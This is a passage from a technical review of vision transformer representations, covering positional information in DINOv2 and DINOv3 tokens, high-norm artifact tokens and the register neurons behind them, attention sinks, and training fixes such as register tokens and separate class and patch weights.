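Fel and colleagues tested whether position alone could produce the smooth colours in DINOv2's PCA maps, since coordinates that change gradually over the grid would give gradual changes of colour. On average, position correlated with roughly the third to fifth components and not with the two largest, so it may tint the blue channel of a typical map but doesn't determine the red and green ones. When they removed the position directions from the tokens of a rabbit photograph and repeated the PCA, the colours still changed smoothly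 and followed the rabbit's outline.

The smoothness is weak evidence of object understanding, because neighbouring patches of a photograph usually look alike. The match with the outline is stronger evidence. PCA ranks components by variance, so position ranks higher when little else in the images varies. In *INSID3*, Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) applied PCA to DINOv3's tokens for noise and flat textures and found a stable pattern tied to the grid. In Pawlowsky and colleagues' maps, left-to-right and top-to-bottom gradients are faint on photographs of dogs and obvious on satellite and microscope images.

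### Subtracting position

Several methods remove position with a projection. If the unit vector *u* points in a position direction, the part of a token *z* along it is (*z* · *u*)*u*, and subtracting this part leaves a vector with no component in that direction. With *z* = (3, 4) and *u* = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). For several directions at right angles to each other, placed in the columns of a matrix *B*, the formula is

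*z*′ = *z* − *zBB*ᵀ.

Choosing *B* is difficult. In *Franca*, Venkataramanan, Pariza and colleagues (2025) train a linear layer to predict each patch's row and column, turn its two weight vectors into perpendicular unit vectors, and project them out. Other directions still contain some positional information, so they train a new predictor on the result and repeat, for eight rounds in all. They merge the combined projection, a single matrix, into the model's last layer, so it adds no computation when the model runs.

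They also sorted patches from a large photograph collection into 65,000 clusters. Many of DINOv2's clusters contained patches from one fixed place in the frame, and the projection spread the clusters out. In a segmentation test that labels patches by their nearest neighbours, their retrained DINOv2-L improved from 33.5 to 37.9 mIoU on ADE20K. That comparison also includes extra training on larger images, so it does not show how much the projection contributed.

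Cuttano and colleagues estimate the position directions from an image of random noise, which contains no objects. They pass it through DINOv3 and use singular value decomposition to find the 500 strongest directions in its patch tokens. They compute the projection once and apply it to every image. Their tests compare the original and projected tokens:

| Test | Model | Original | Position removed |
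|---|---|---|---|
| Matching object parts between photographs (% correct) | DINOv3-B | 59.8 | 66.4 |
| Matching object parts between photographs (% correct) | DINOv3-L | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| Matching object parts between photographs (% correct) | DINOv2 | 66.8 | 67.1 |
| Segmentation from one labelled example (mIoU) | DINOv3-L | 54.5 | 57.6 |

DINOv3-B is worse at matching parts than the older DINOv2 before the correction, but nearly as good after it. Its false matches typically lie at the same place in both images, often on plain background where there is little content to compare. The correction barely helps DINOv2, even though position is easy to decode from its tokens. A linear probe can detect a positional signal that is too weak to change which tokens are most similar.

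The 500 directions are about half of the 1,024 in DINOv3-L and far more than the two that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2. Some of them probably encode something other than position. Cuttano and colleagues checked whether the projection discards useful content by using PCA to reduce the original and projected tokens to 32 dimensions. The projected tokens matched parts 7.8 points more accurately at a stricter threshold. Cuttano and colleagues still use the original tokens to group patches within one image, because nearby patches often belong to the same object. *DINO-KNN* (2026) uses the same projection to segment images by nearest neighbours.

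In an earlier method, *Denoising Vision Transformers* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) takes many random crops of one image, resizes and flips them, and runs each through the model. Content should move with the pixels, while a position pattern should stay in the same grid cells. The method fits these two parts and a small remainder to the tokens, then trains a single transformer layer to predict the content part from the tokens. With DINOv2-B, segmentation rose from 83.60 to 84.84 mIoU on the VOC2012 benchmark and from 47.29 to 48.66 on ADE20K. A method that finds the main object without labels improved from 30.8% to 58.0% correct on VOC2007.

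Combining many crops helps even without modelling position. In a nearest-neighbour segmentation test, the full method raised the score from 65.35 to 70.94, and a version without the position pattern achieved almost half of that gain, reaching 67.81. Yang and colleagues trace the irregular spots in feature maps mainly to position embeddings. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (2025) disputes this and finds that position embeddings cannot fully account for them.

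Pawlowsky and colleagues measured how well a patch's position can still be predicted from DINOv2-S tokens after the denoising layer. R² on micrographs fell only from 0.86 to 0.80, and setting the four most positional channels to zero gave 0.84. They then replaced the position embeddings with ALiBi, which lowers the attention score between two patches in proportion to their distance. They measured distance as if opposite edges of the image touched, so no patch was nearer to an edge than any other. After they trained this modified model to reproduce the original's outputs, R² dropped to −0.06, no better than guessing the average position, and segmentation accuracy hardly changed. The modified model performs worse on large objects, for which its tokens represent local colour and texture more than the object as a whole.

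### A cue that always sits in one corner

When Pawlowsky and colleagues clustered DINOv2's tokens for a micrograph of an alloy with the same structure throughout, the clusters divided the image by vertical position or by distance from the centre. In a photograph, a cluster like that could be mistaken for a "background" or "lower edge of the object" concept. Sparse autoencoders also pick up position. The one that Fel and colleagues trained has features for the left, right and bottom of the image.

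A watermark that always occupies the same corner is even harder to interpret, because the watermark and the corner occur together in the data. Suppose the watermark raises a feature from 0 to 8 in the bottom-right token, and 30% of the images have it. The average value at that position is then 2.4, and subtracting it leaves 5.6 in the marked images and −2.4 in the others. If every image has the watermark, the average is 8 and the subtraction erases the watermark's effect. A projection learned from the same images can also remove some or all of this effect, since the watermark predicts a patch's coordinates so well. Estimating position from noise or from unrelated images avoids this problem.

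Removing position can also hide part of what a classifier uses. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) defines position bias as how much positional information makes a dataset easier to solve. A watermark that always appears in the same corner may create such a bias, because a network can learn to respond to the mark only there. In a harmless example from Cuttano and colleagues, a patch near the top of a photograph is more likely to be sky, so its position helps a model label it.

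To test whether the feature responds to the watermark or to the corner, an investigator can paste the mark somewhere else, fill its old corner with background, and compare the feature's value at both places with its value in the original image. If the high value moves with the mark, the feature responds to the mark. If it remains in the empty corner, the feature responds to position. If it disappears from both, the feature may respond only to the mark in that corner.

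When the mark is difficult to cut out, re-cropping the image moves all of its contents together. Shifting the crop by a whole number of patches leaves the pixels inside each remaining patch unchanged, so any difference in a patch's token must come from its new position or its new surroundings. Comparing several shifts helps to separate the two effects. Flips and rotations can't replace shifts because they leave every patch at the same distance from the centre. Pawlowsky and colleagues note that this is why earlier attempts to remove position by averaging over flipped and rotated copies failed to remove patterns centred on the middle of the image.

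## Where artifact tokens appear and which neurons create them

An artifact token has lost much of its patch's content and position, so a map built from patch tokens is unreliable wherever one occurs. Darcet and colleagues found these tokens while investigating why DINOv2 was worse than the older DINO at finding objects. LOST, which locates the main object in a photograph by comparing patch features, was right for 61.9% of images in the VOC2007 collection with DINO but only 35.3% with DINOv2. The norms of the patch tokens also differed, forming one group in DINO and two in DINOv2-g.

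### The second peak in the norms

Darcet and colleagues chose the cutoff of 150 by hand to separate the two peaks in DINOv2-g's distribution of token norms, and 2.37% of the model's patch tokens exceed it. In *SINDER*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) measured average norms of 434.0 for artifact tokens and 57.6 for the others on 500 ImageNet photographs.

Artifact tokens separate from the other tokens around layer 15 of 40, and they first appear about a third of the way through training. Of the six DINOv2 model sizes Darcet and colleagues compared, only Large, Huge and giant had them.

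Right after the patch embedding, before attention could mix information between positions, patches that later became artifacts were much more similar to their four neighbours than other patches were to theirs.

Darcet and colleagues propose that large models, after enough training, learn to recognise redundant patches and use their tokens to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. The model loses little by overwriting the token for one patch of sky when the patches around it look the same. The proposal fits the probe results, although those show only that the tokens store the information, not that later layers retrieve it. Darcet and colleagues could not determine which aspects of training cause artifacts to appear.

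### Borders, stripes and fixed cells

Artifacts in DINOv2-g are more common near the edges of the image than in the centre. Darcet and colleagues attribute this to the plain background around a centred object.

The official DINOv2 model also has artifacts in vertical stripes that are unrelated to image content. During training, the code shrinks a 16 by 16 grid of position embeddings to 7 by 7 without antialiasing, the smoothing that normally precedes such a reduction. Darcet and colleagues sent equal gradients back through this operation and got a similar striped pattern, so some cells receive more of the training signal than others. The models they trained with antialiasing had no stripes.

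Position embeddings alone can determine where an artifact appears. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which describes a robot controller, traces unreadable attention maps to the position embeddings of SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2. One cell's embedding had a norm of 313, compared with an average of 22, and most of that norm came from a single coordinate. The tokens at a few such cells drew attention regardless of what the robot's cameras saw there. An investigator who found the same bright spot in every image's attention map might suspect a watermark or a camera defect rather than the model's weights. Running the model on a blank image would help tell these causes apart.

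### How far the pattern extends

Baxevanakis and colleagues checked the original observations on a wider range of models. They compared high-norm patches with their neighbours, using the same top-2% cutoff as in their probes.

| Model | Separate or unusually high norms at the output? | Do high-norm patches resemble their neighbours more than others do? |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | No | Not reported |
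| DINOv2-S | No | No, less than others |
| DINOv2-B | No | Not reported |
| DINOv2-g | Yes | Yes |
| DeiT-III-M | Yes | Yes |
| OpenCLIP-B | Yes | Yes |
| Swin-S | Yes, in clusters that follow the image content | Slightly |
| PVT-b2 | Yes | No |

The size threshold that Darcet and colleagues found applies only to the DINOv2 family. OpenCLIP-B has fewer than 300 million parameters, yet its largest norms are higher than those of the much bigger OpenCLIP-H. Artifacts are linked to redundant patches in the plain vision transformers that have them. In DINOv2-g, artifact patches are about 2.5 times as likely as other patches to be in low-information areas.

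The link does not hold in the hierarchical designs. In PVT-b2, a linear probe recovered the position of every high-norm token, against 37.8% of ordinary tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues conclude that high-norm tokens in this model carry more positional information. But PVT's final grid may have only 49 cells, in which case 2% of tokens is about one per image. If that token is nearly always in the same few cells, a probe could score 100% even if the token does not encode position in any general way.

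Labeling a fixed percentage of tokens as outliers also produces "outliers" in any model, because every set of tokens has a top 2%. If the norms follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, the top 2% are the tokens with norms above about 60, which is only a fifth above average and part of the same group as the rest. A fixed norm cutoff can also mislabel tokens. In DeiT-III-S, most tokens have norms between 200 and 900, so the cutoff of 150 from DINOv2-g would label nearly all of them as artifacts. It is safer to plot the norms first and look for a second peak.

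The choice of cutoff affects what a study can conclude. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) took the top 2.37% of tokens by norm at layer 8 of DINOv2-S and concluded that outlier tokens mainly carry texture and background structure. Removing these tokens' most active features hardly changed the model's output. Since the distribution of token norms at DINOv2-S's output has no second peak, the selected tokens may simply have been ordinary tokens with the highest norms, in which case the result is weak evidence about the artifacts in DINOv2-g.

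Whether small models have artifact tokens is not quite settled, because a norm map of the output can miss tokens that stood out earlier in the network. *Randomized-MLP Regularization Improves Domain Adaptation and Interpretability in DINOv2* (2025) reports that DINOv2-S also repurposes patch tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues found tokens with unusually long key vectors in the model's last block, and most of these tokens looked normal in the final norm map.

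They also found patches in DINOv2-L that dominate the class token's attention map but have ordinary norms at the output, so they recommend treating high attention and high norm as separate properties. Part of the mismatch may arise because the last attention step uses the tokens before the drop in norms that Jiang and colleagues saw in the last layer. Comparing the attention map with norms from one layer earlier would show how many of these patches still have ordinary norms.

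### The neurons behind the large norms

Jiang and colleagues looked for the component that makes the norms grow. A token can gain length from the attention step or from the MLP. Each of the 3,072 numbers in the middle of a Base-size model's MLP is the activation of one neuron. Every neuron *n* has a fixed output vector *w*ₙ, which the MLP multiplies by the neuron's activation *a*ₙ before adding everything to the token:

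change in token = Σₙ *a*ₙ*w*ₙ + *b*, where *b* is a constant vector.

A few neurons with high activations and large output weights can therefore make a token many times longer in one step.

In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, Jiang and colleagues measured the largest patch norm after each attention step and MLP, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. This norm jumped after the MLP of layer 6. The class token's strongest attention to any single patch rose only after that, which suggests that the large norm attracts the attention rather than the reverse.

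They then compared layer-6 neuron activations on the highest-norm patch and a random ordinary patch. Fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active on the artifact. Maps of these neurons' activations matched the norm map almost perfectly, with high values at every artifact in the image and low values elsewhere. In DINOv2-L, the jump came at the layer-17 MLP, and fewer than 25 neurons stood out.

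Jiang and colleagues call these "register neurons" and find them automatically as follows:

1. Run the model on a set of images and mark every token whose norm exceeds a threshold (75 for OpenCLIP).
2. For each neuron in the layers before the artifacts emerge, average its activation over the marked tokens of each image, then average over the images.
3. Return the neurons with the highest averages (the top 10 for OpenCLIP).

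With *O*ᵢ for the set of marked tokens in image *i* and *M* for the number of images, the score of neuron *n* is

score(*n*) = (1/*M*) Σᵢ (1/|*O*ᵢ|) Σₚ *a*ₙ(*i*, *p*), summing over the tokens *p* in *O*ᵢ.

The search in OpenCLIP stops at layer 5, because changing the neurons found there automatically changes the activations in layer 6. For DINOv2-L, the method uses layers up to 17, a threshold of 150 and the top 45 neurons.

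The score doesn't include activations on ordinary tokens, so a neuron that is highly active on every patch would also rank near the top. Editing the selected neurons is therefore necessary to test whether they create the artifacts.

### Moving artifacts around the image

The edit copies each register neuron's highest activation in the image to a chosen token and sets the neuron to zero on all other tokens. If a neuron has activations of 0.1, 9, 0.2 and 0 on four patch tokens and the fourth is the chosen one, the edited activations are 0, 0, 0 and 9. The rest of the network runs as usual.

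When Jiang and colleagues chose a target patch at random, that patch took on the large norm and received strong attention from the class token, while the other patches lost both. With several targets, they could arrange the artifacts in the shape of a heart.

Two control experiments show that the choice of neurons matters. Applying the same edit to random neurons left the target patch's norm low, as did giving them the register neurons' high activations. So a neuron needs both a high activation and an output vector that points in the right direction. The output vectors of OpenCLIP's register neurons share unusually large weights in a few coordinates, such as 408 and 579, and random neurons lack these large weights.

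These experiments explain how a token becomes an artifact once the register neurons are active on it, but not why those neurons respond to plain background. Jiang and colleagues note that attention layers and position embeddings may also contribute, as the SigLIP example suggests.

### A blank token, or none at all

The edit can also target a token that isn't a patch. Jiang and colleagues added a token of zeros to the input, which they call a test-time register, and moved the artifacts there. It needs no training, unlike the register tokens that Darcet and colleagues introduced. Filling the token with random numbers or the average patch token worked equally well, probably because the register neurons' contribution is much larger than the starting values.

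Moving the artifacts out of the image left OpenCLIP ViT-B/16's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet unchanged at 71.3%. In this test, the model has no training on the task and chooses the category name whose text vector is closest to the image vector. If the pixels under the artifacts had been important for the information stored there, the move should have changed the accuracy.

When Jiang and colleagues deleted the artifacts by setting the register neurons to zero everywhere, without providing a replacement, accuracy fell by 15.7 percentage points to 55.6%.

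The softmax could explain this result even if the model lost no information about the image. In the earlier example with attention scores of 0, 0, 0 and 2, suppose the fourth token has a value vector of zero. The first three tokens receive weights of 0.096 each, so the head adds only 29% of their average value vector. If the fourth token becomes ordinary, with a score of 0 and a normal value vector, all four weights are 0.25 and the head adds the full average of the four. The head then makes a much larger change to the token it is updating, even though the fourth token supplied no information before it became ordinary.

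Jiang and colleagues found direct support for this kind of explanation. They kept the register neurons at zero but gave every attention head one extra key and value. These were averaged from a test-time register over 1,000 images, so they were the same for every new image. Accuracy returned to 71.3%. To recognise ImageNet categories, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 seems to need something constant that attracts attention, and does not need the artifact tokens to carry information about the particular image.

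### What test-time registers improve

Jiang and colleagues tested the edited models on several other tasks and included the version of DINOv2-L trained with registers. No such version of OpenCLIP was available.

| Test | Model | Original | Test-time register | Trained registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, linear probe (%) | DINOv2-L | 86.3 | 86.3 | 86.7 |
| ADE20K segmentation, linear probe (mIoU) | DINOv2-L | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
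| Depth error, linear probe (lower is better) | DINOv2-L | 0.387 | 0.378 | 0.382 |
| Finding objects with LOST, VOC2007 (% correct) | DINOv2-L | 32.2 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
| Finding objects with LOST, VOC2007 (% correct) | OpenCLIP | 30.8 | 30.9 | – |
| Attention map as an outline of the object (mIoU) | DINOv2-L | 38.3 | 38.9 | 33.9 |
| Attention map as an outline of the object (mIoU) | OpenCLIP | 34.7 | 40.0 | – |

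Artifacts do little harm to a trained probe, which can learn to ignore them. They do much more harm to LOST, which has no training step of its own. LOST starts from the patch similar to the fewest others, assuming that objects are smaller than the background. A few artifact tokens that resemble each other and nothing else would satisfy that rule, which probably explains the gain of more than 21 points for DINOv2-L.

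OpenCLIP gains almost nothing on this test. Darcet and colleagues saw the same result with trained registers. They also found that artifacts are visible in OpenCLIP's key and query vectors but not in its value vectors, which LOST can use instead. The size of the improvement therefore depends on which vectors an investigator uses.

The edit also works in LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, which combines a CLIP image encoder with a language model. Moving the activations of 100 neurons into a test-time register left the average score on eight benchmarks unchanged at 46.2. Before the edit, the language model's attention to the image had bright spots at the artifact tokens. Afterwards, it was easier to see which part of the image the model attended to when it answered a question.

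Moving an artifact onto a patch can also hide that patch from the model. Jiang and colleagues used this against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on an object and CLIP names the word instead of the object. On about 1,000 such photographs, the attack worked 50.5% of the time. After text-recognition software found the writing and the edit placed artifacts over it, the attack worked 7.5% of the time. Painting over the text with its average colour had nearly the same effect, with a success rate of 7.6%.

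The match suggests that the patch's local information disappears from the computation, since a copy elsewhere would have kept the attack working. An investigator could use the same edit on a suspected watermark without altering the photograph. However, the edit has to happen before attention copies the watermark to other tokens, which may already have occurred by the time the register neurons act.

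### Attention sinks in language models

Language models have similar tokens, often at the start of the text, which attract a lot of attention even when they mean little. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks and the extreme coordinate values behind them massive activations. According to Jiang and colleagues, these values can be 10,000 times the average activation in a language model but are smaller in vision transformers, usually below 500. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes the outlier patches of vision transformers in the same terms. These patches' activations change little between images, so they act much like a constant built into the attention step.

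### Does an artifact token contain anything about the image?

Wang and colleagues argue that artifact tokens are nearly the same for every image and so contain essentially no information about the input, local or global. In DINOv2-g, the average angle between artifact tokens from the same image was 3.1 degrees, compared with 72.8 degrees between patch tokens in general. When they averaged each image's artifact tokens and compared the averages across images, the angle was only 5.5 degrees.

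They explain the common direction with the power method from linear algebra. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by the same matrix turns it towards the direction that the matrix stretches most. For example, if a matrix doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, ten multiplications turn (1, 1) into (1024, 1) and (1, 5) into (1024, 5). The angle between the two vectors falls from 34 degrees to about a fifth of a degree.

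To apply this to DINOv2-g, Wang and colleagues approximated each layer by a matrix. When the input is a single token, all the attention goes to it, so the attention step becomes almost linear. For the MLP, they fitted a linear approximation to its outputs on 100,000 random inputs. They then multiplied the matrices of successive layers and calculated the direction in which the product stretches vectors most. After layer 20, this direction was very close to that of the real artifact tokens, although the calculation used no images.

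The theory predicts the direction of artifact tokens well, but not which tokens become artifacts. All patch tokens pass through the same weights, yet only about 2% become artifacts. Register neurons could explain this, since they are active on only some tokens, and their shared output weights would push every artifact in a similar direction. But Jiang and colleagues studied different models, so nobody has shown that the two accounts describe the same mechanism in DINOv2-g.

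Probes could usually identify the model of aircraft in a photograph from a single artifact token, which conflicts with the claim that artifact tokens contain no image information.

Lappe and Giese showed that the two findings are compatible. They studied the version of DINOv2-g with trained registers, where the registers have taken over the role of artifact tokens. In the second-to-last layer, the register with the largest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, an angle of about 2.7 degrees. But a few huge coordinates dominated the vector and mostly determined the cosine similarity, so the other coordinates can vary from image to image with almost no effect on the angle.

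In the power-method example, too, the vectors (1024, 1) and (1024, 5) have a cosine similarity above 0.9999, but a linear probe can still distinguish them by giving the first coordinate a weight of zero and using the second.

The network can do something similar. Before each attention step, layer normalisation rescales the token and multiplies every coordinate by its own learned weight. Lappe and Giese found that the huge coordinates were much smaller after normalisation. In the example, a weight of 0.001 on the first coordinate turns the vectors into (1.024, 1) and (1.024, 5), which are 34 degrees apart again. The matrices that produce keys and values can then suppress the first coordinate further.

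This explains how image-specific information can survive in the token and reach the attention step, but not whether the model uses it. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, tested this by changing what attention heads read from sink tokens. They distinguish two kinds of sink in pretrained vision transformers:

- A null sink has a value vector close to zero, in DINOv2-g less than a fifth of the usual length. A head that attends to it adds almost nothing, so the sink works as an off switch. These are most common in the early and middle layers.
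- A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary length, so the head adds nearly the same vector to every token. These are most common in the deeper layers.

When Fesser and colleagues set a null sink's value to zero, the final patch tokens changed very little, as expected, but zeroing a broadcast sink's value changed them substantially. Replacing a broadcast sink's value with one from another image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with the value of an ordinary token. In the heads they tested, most of what the sink broadcasts is therefore the same for every image.

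Together with the constant keys and values that restored OpenCLIP's accuracy, this suggests that much of an artifact token's influence does not depend on the image, even when a probe can read a lot about the image from it. Image-specific use is still possible, because Fesser and colleagues measured changes in the patch tokens and could have missed a head that passes image information only to the class token. A small change to the tokens could also greatly affect a classifier that depends on one feature. If a model is suspected of using a watermark, an investigator could swap the artifact tokens' values between marked and unmarked photographs and check whether the predicted category changes.

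## Training models with register tokens and other changes

Jiang and colleagues moved artifacts out of models that had already been trained, whereas registers in their original form are part of the model from the first training step. Researchers have also tried other training changes that aim to keep patch tokens local while the class token still learns to summarise the image.

### Adding registers and discarding them

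Darcet and colleagues add registers to the sequence right after the patch embedding. With four registers, a ViT-B/16 processes 201 tokens: one class token, four registers and 196 patch tokens. The four registers add less than 2% to the computation. Each register starts from a learned vector that is the same for every image and passes through all the layers like any other token. The model discards the registers at the end, both in training and in use, so the training objective doesn't apply to them directly. A register can affect the output only if other tokens attend to it. The idea comes from a translation model with extra memory tokens.

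Darcet and colleagues trained three kinds of model with and without four registers: a Base-size DeiT-III and a Large DINOv2, both on ImageNet-22k (a much larger version of ImageNet), and a Base-size OpenCLIP on licensed images and text from Shutterstock. The large norms disappeared from the patch tokens of all three. In DINOv2, the registers had the large norms instead. Linear probes gave these results:

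| Model | Registers | ImageNet (%) | ADE20K segmentation (mIoU) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 0 | 84.7 | 38.9 | 0.511 |
| DeiT-III | 4 | 84.7 | 39.1 | 0.512 |
| OpenCLIP | 0 | 78.2 | 26.6 | 0.702 |
| OpenCLIP | 4 | 78.1 | 26.7 | 0.661 |
| DINOv2 | 0 | 84.3 | 46.6 | 0.378 |
| DINOv2 | 4 | 84.8 | 47.9 | 0.366 |

ImageNet accuracy hardly moves, and OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy only goes from 59.9% to 60.1%. DINOv2 is the only model whose segmentation score rises by more than 0.2 points. Two later comparisons of Large DINOv2 models make that gain look less certain:

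| Study | ADE20K, no registers | ADE20K, registers | Depth error, no registers | Depth error, registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darcet and colleagues | 46.6 | 47.9 | 0.378 | 0.366 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 48.2 | 49.1 | 0.387 | 0.382 |
| Marouani and colleagues | 45.7 | 45.6 | 0.389 | 0.372 |

Marouani and colleagues also trained models on ImageNet-22k with the DINOv2 recipe, and adding registers did not change the ADE20K score. A gain of about one point from one pair of models is modest evidence, because two training runs of the same model can differ by chance. Depth error falls with registers in all three studies, though the depth probe also takes the class token as input.

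### Finding objects with LOST

Registers make a much larger difference to LOST, which draws a box around one object in a photograph without using any labels:

1. Take the dot product of every pair of patch vectors, and count two patches as similar if it is positive.
2. Choose the patch with the fewest similar patches as the seed.
3. Add patches that are similar to the seed and also have few similar patches themselves.
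4. Mark every patch that is similar to this group overall, and draw a box around the marked region containing the seed.

The box is correct if it overlaps a labelled object's box by more than half of the area the two cover together.

Suppose an image has 70 patches of grass, 27 of a dog and 3 artifacts on the grass, and each kind is similar only to its own kind. A grass patch then has 69 similar patches, a dog patch has 26 and an artifact has 2. LOST starts from the patch with the fewest similar patches, so it picks an artifact and draws its box somewhere on the grass. If the three artifacts were ordinary grass patches, it would start from the dog.

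Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on three collections of photographs (% correct):

| Model | Registers | VOC2007 | VOC2012 | COCO 20k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 0 | 11.7 | 13.1 | 10.7 |
| DeiT-III | 4 | 27.1 | 32.7 | 25.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 0 | 38.8 | 44.3 | 31.0 |
| OpenCLIP | 4 | 37.1 | 42.0 | 27.9 |
| DINOv2 | 0 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 26.9 |
| DINOv2 | 4 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 42.0 |

DeiT-III's LOST scores more than double and DINOv2's rise by 15 to 20 points, while OpenCLIP's fall slightly on every collection. LOST used OpenCLIP's value vectors, which were already free of artifacts, but that does not explain why the scores fell. LOST also used value vectors for DeiT-III, which improved greatly, so value vectors cannot filter out artifacts in every model.

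Even with registers, DINOv2 stays below the 61.9% that the original DINO reached on VOC2007, so artifacts were probably not the only reason for the gap. LOST scores also depend on how well a map matches the object that people labelled. If a classifier relied on a watermark in the background, a map that highlighted the watermark would count as a failure.

### How many registers a model needs

Darcet and colleagues trained Large DINOv2 models with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts and gave most of the benefit for segmentation and depth estimation. Performance on these tasks peaked at an intermediate number of registers, while ImageNet accuracy improved with more. Darcet and colleagues used four registers in their other experiments.

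Results for models trained on labels are mixed. Hugging Face's *Searching for Better ViT Baselines*, a collection of small classifiers, includes two model sizes that were each trained with one register and with four. ImageNet accuracy was higher with four registers than with one, by 0.01 points in one size and 0.08 in the other. However, Fuller, Yassin and colleagues (2025) found in *Thicker and Quicker* that 16 registers worked best for their classifiers.

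One possible explanation is that a single register is enough to hold the large activations that would otherwise appear in patch tokens, while further registers give the model more capacity to process image-level information. Jiang and colleagues found some support for this in a DINOv2-L trained with four registers. They measured what the registers add to the other tokens in the last attention layer, then built a single token to reproduce it. The two contributions had a cosine similarity of 0.834, so the single token reproduced most of the effect but missed a noticeable part.

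The four registers also differ from one another. In one of Darcet and colleagues' models, one register attended mostly to the borders of the image and the others more to the centre. In some photographs, different registers attended to different objects, although the training objective did not require this.

Specialised attention does not show that the model depends on what each register contains. A common test sets the registers to zero and measures the drop in performance. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, found drops of up to 36.6 points in DINOv2 with registers and in DINOv3, but concluded that the test exaggerates how much the content matters. Setting a register to zero removes both its content and any constant contribution that the rest of the network relies on, as deleting OpenCLIP's artifacts did.

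### Registers in small models

Bach, Bakker and colleagues (2025) repeated the register experiment with DeiT-III Small in *Registers in Small Vision Transformers* and found high-norm tokens there too. Registers only partially reduced the artifacts, whereas Darcet and colleagues had reported that registers removed them entirely. The maps became easier to interpret, performance improved modestly overall, and the benefit varied between images and tasks.

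The choice of cutoff may account for some of the disagreement, since norms in DeiT-III Small are spread over a wide range.

Baxevanakis and colleagues compared the released DINOv2 models with and without registers, using the official classifiers (ImageNet accuracy in %):

| DINOv2 size | No registers | Registers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 81.15 | 81.65 | 0.50 |
| Base | 84.33 | 84.71 | 0.38 |
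| Large | 86.12 | 86.80 | 0.68 |
| Giant | 86.90 | 87.29 | 0.39 |

Every model becomes slightly more accurate with registers. The Small and Base models gain about as much as the giant one, even though, without registers, the giant model had a separate group of high-norm tokens at the output and they did not. Removing artifacts is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the higher accuracy. The extra tokens may give the model more capacity, or the training runs may have differed in other ways. The benefit to attention maps is clearer, because the bright spots in DINOv2-g's maps disappear when the model is trained with registers.

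### Separate weights for class and patch tokens

The image-level training objective may also cause non-local patch tokens. Darcet and colleagues saw no artifacts in MAE, which learns only by reconstructing hidden patches, and they suspect this is because its training doesn't require the model to gather information about the whole image. The tradeoff is a much weaker summary of the image, with a linear probe on a Large MAE reaching only about 75% on ImageNet.

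Marouani and colleagues keep the image-level objective but give the class token and the patch tokens different weights in parts of the network. They started from the finding that, in the pretrained models they examined, the normalisation layer before each attention step made the class token much less similar to the patch tokens, even though it applied the same weights to both.

The layer can separate class tokens from patch tokens because some coordinates are large in only one type of token. For example, a class token (2, 0, 6) and a patch token (0, 2, 6) have a cosine similarity of 0.9. If the layer multiplies the third coordinate by 0.1, they become (2, 0, 0.6) and (0, 2, 0.6), and the similarity falls to 0.08. The real layer also centres and rescales each token. Marouani and colleagues argue that a model with shared weights has to use some of its capacity for this separation.

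In their design, the two types of token still exchange information through attention, and only the weights applied before or after it differ. Each token still passes through one set of weights per layer, so the model stores more parameters but does no extra computation. They trained Large DINOv2 models for 600,000 steps, varying which parts had separate weights. "Projections" in the table are the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. Both the projections and the MLPs are separate only in the first third of the layers. The segmentation and depth results are each averages over three datasets.

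| Parts with separate weights | Extra parameters | ImageNet (%) | Segmentation (mIoU) | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.4 | 64.5 | 1.232 |
| Projections only | – | 85.4 | 64.7 | 1.211 |
| Normalisation | 0.05% | 85.1 | 65.6 | 1.178 |
| Normalisation and projections | 8% | 85.2 | 66.6 | 1.165 |
| Normalisation and MLPs | 22% | 85.1 | 65.2 | 1.189 |

The number of parameters does not explain the gain, since separating the MLPs adds the most parameters but helps less than separating only the normalisation layers. The gain also depends on which layers are separated. When Marouani and colleagues separated all the parts of each layer in the first half of the network, the segmentation score rose to 65.7, but it stayed at 64.5 when they did this in the second half.

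The models in this table use an attention bias instead of registers. The bias is a learned addition to the keys and values of every attention head, and it does not depend on the image. According to Marouani and colleagues, it reduces high-norm artifacts about as well as registers do. It also scores slightly higher on ADE20K, with 46.2 mIoU against 45.6 for four registers. This is further evidence that much of the artifacts' influence does not depend on the image.

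Separate weights also raise the ADE20K score of a model with registers from 45.6 to 47.5, and that of a model with neither registers nor an attention bias from 45.7 to 47.3. The similar gains suggest that artifacts are only part of what makes patch tokens less useful for segmentation. In maps of the main directions of variation, models with separate weights show less noise on textures and plain areas, even when the comparison model has registers.

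The benefit varies by model. On ADE20K, a Base-size DINOv2 gains only 0.2 points, a Huge DINOv2 gains 1.1 and a Base-size DeiT-III gains 0.9. A Large DeiT-III does not benefit. Its segmentation score on the VOC dataset peaks in the middle of training and then drops, which Marouani and colleagues attribute to the lack of any training objective on the patch tokens.

Keeping the class token out of the main layers works less well. In CaiT, an older design, only the patch tokens go through the main layers, and the class token reads from them in two extra layers at the end. Marouani and colleagues trained a CaiT with the DINOv2 method and got 84.0% on ImageNet and 43.5 mIoU on ADE20K, compared with 85.3% and 45.7 for the ordinary design. The class token's presence in the early layers is therefore not what harms the patch tokens.

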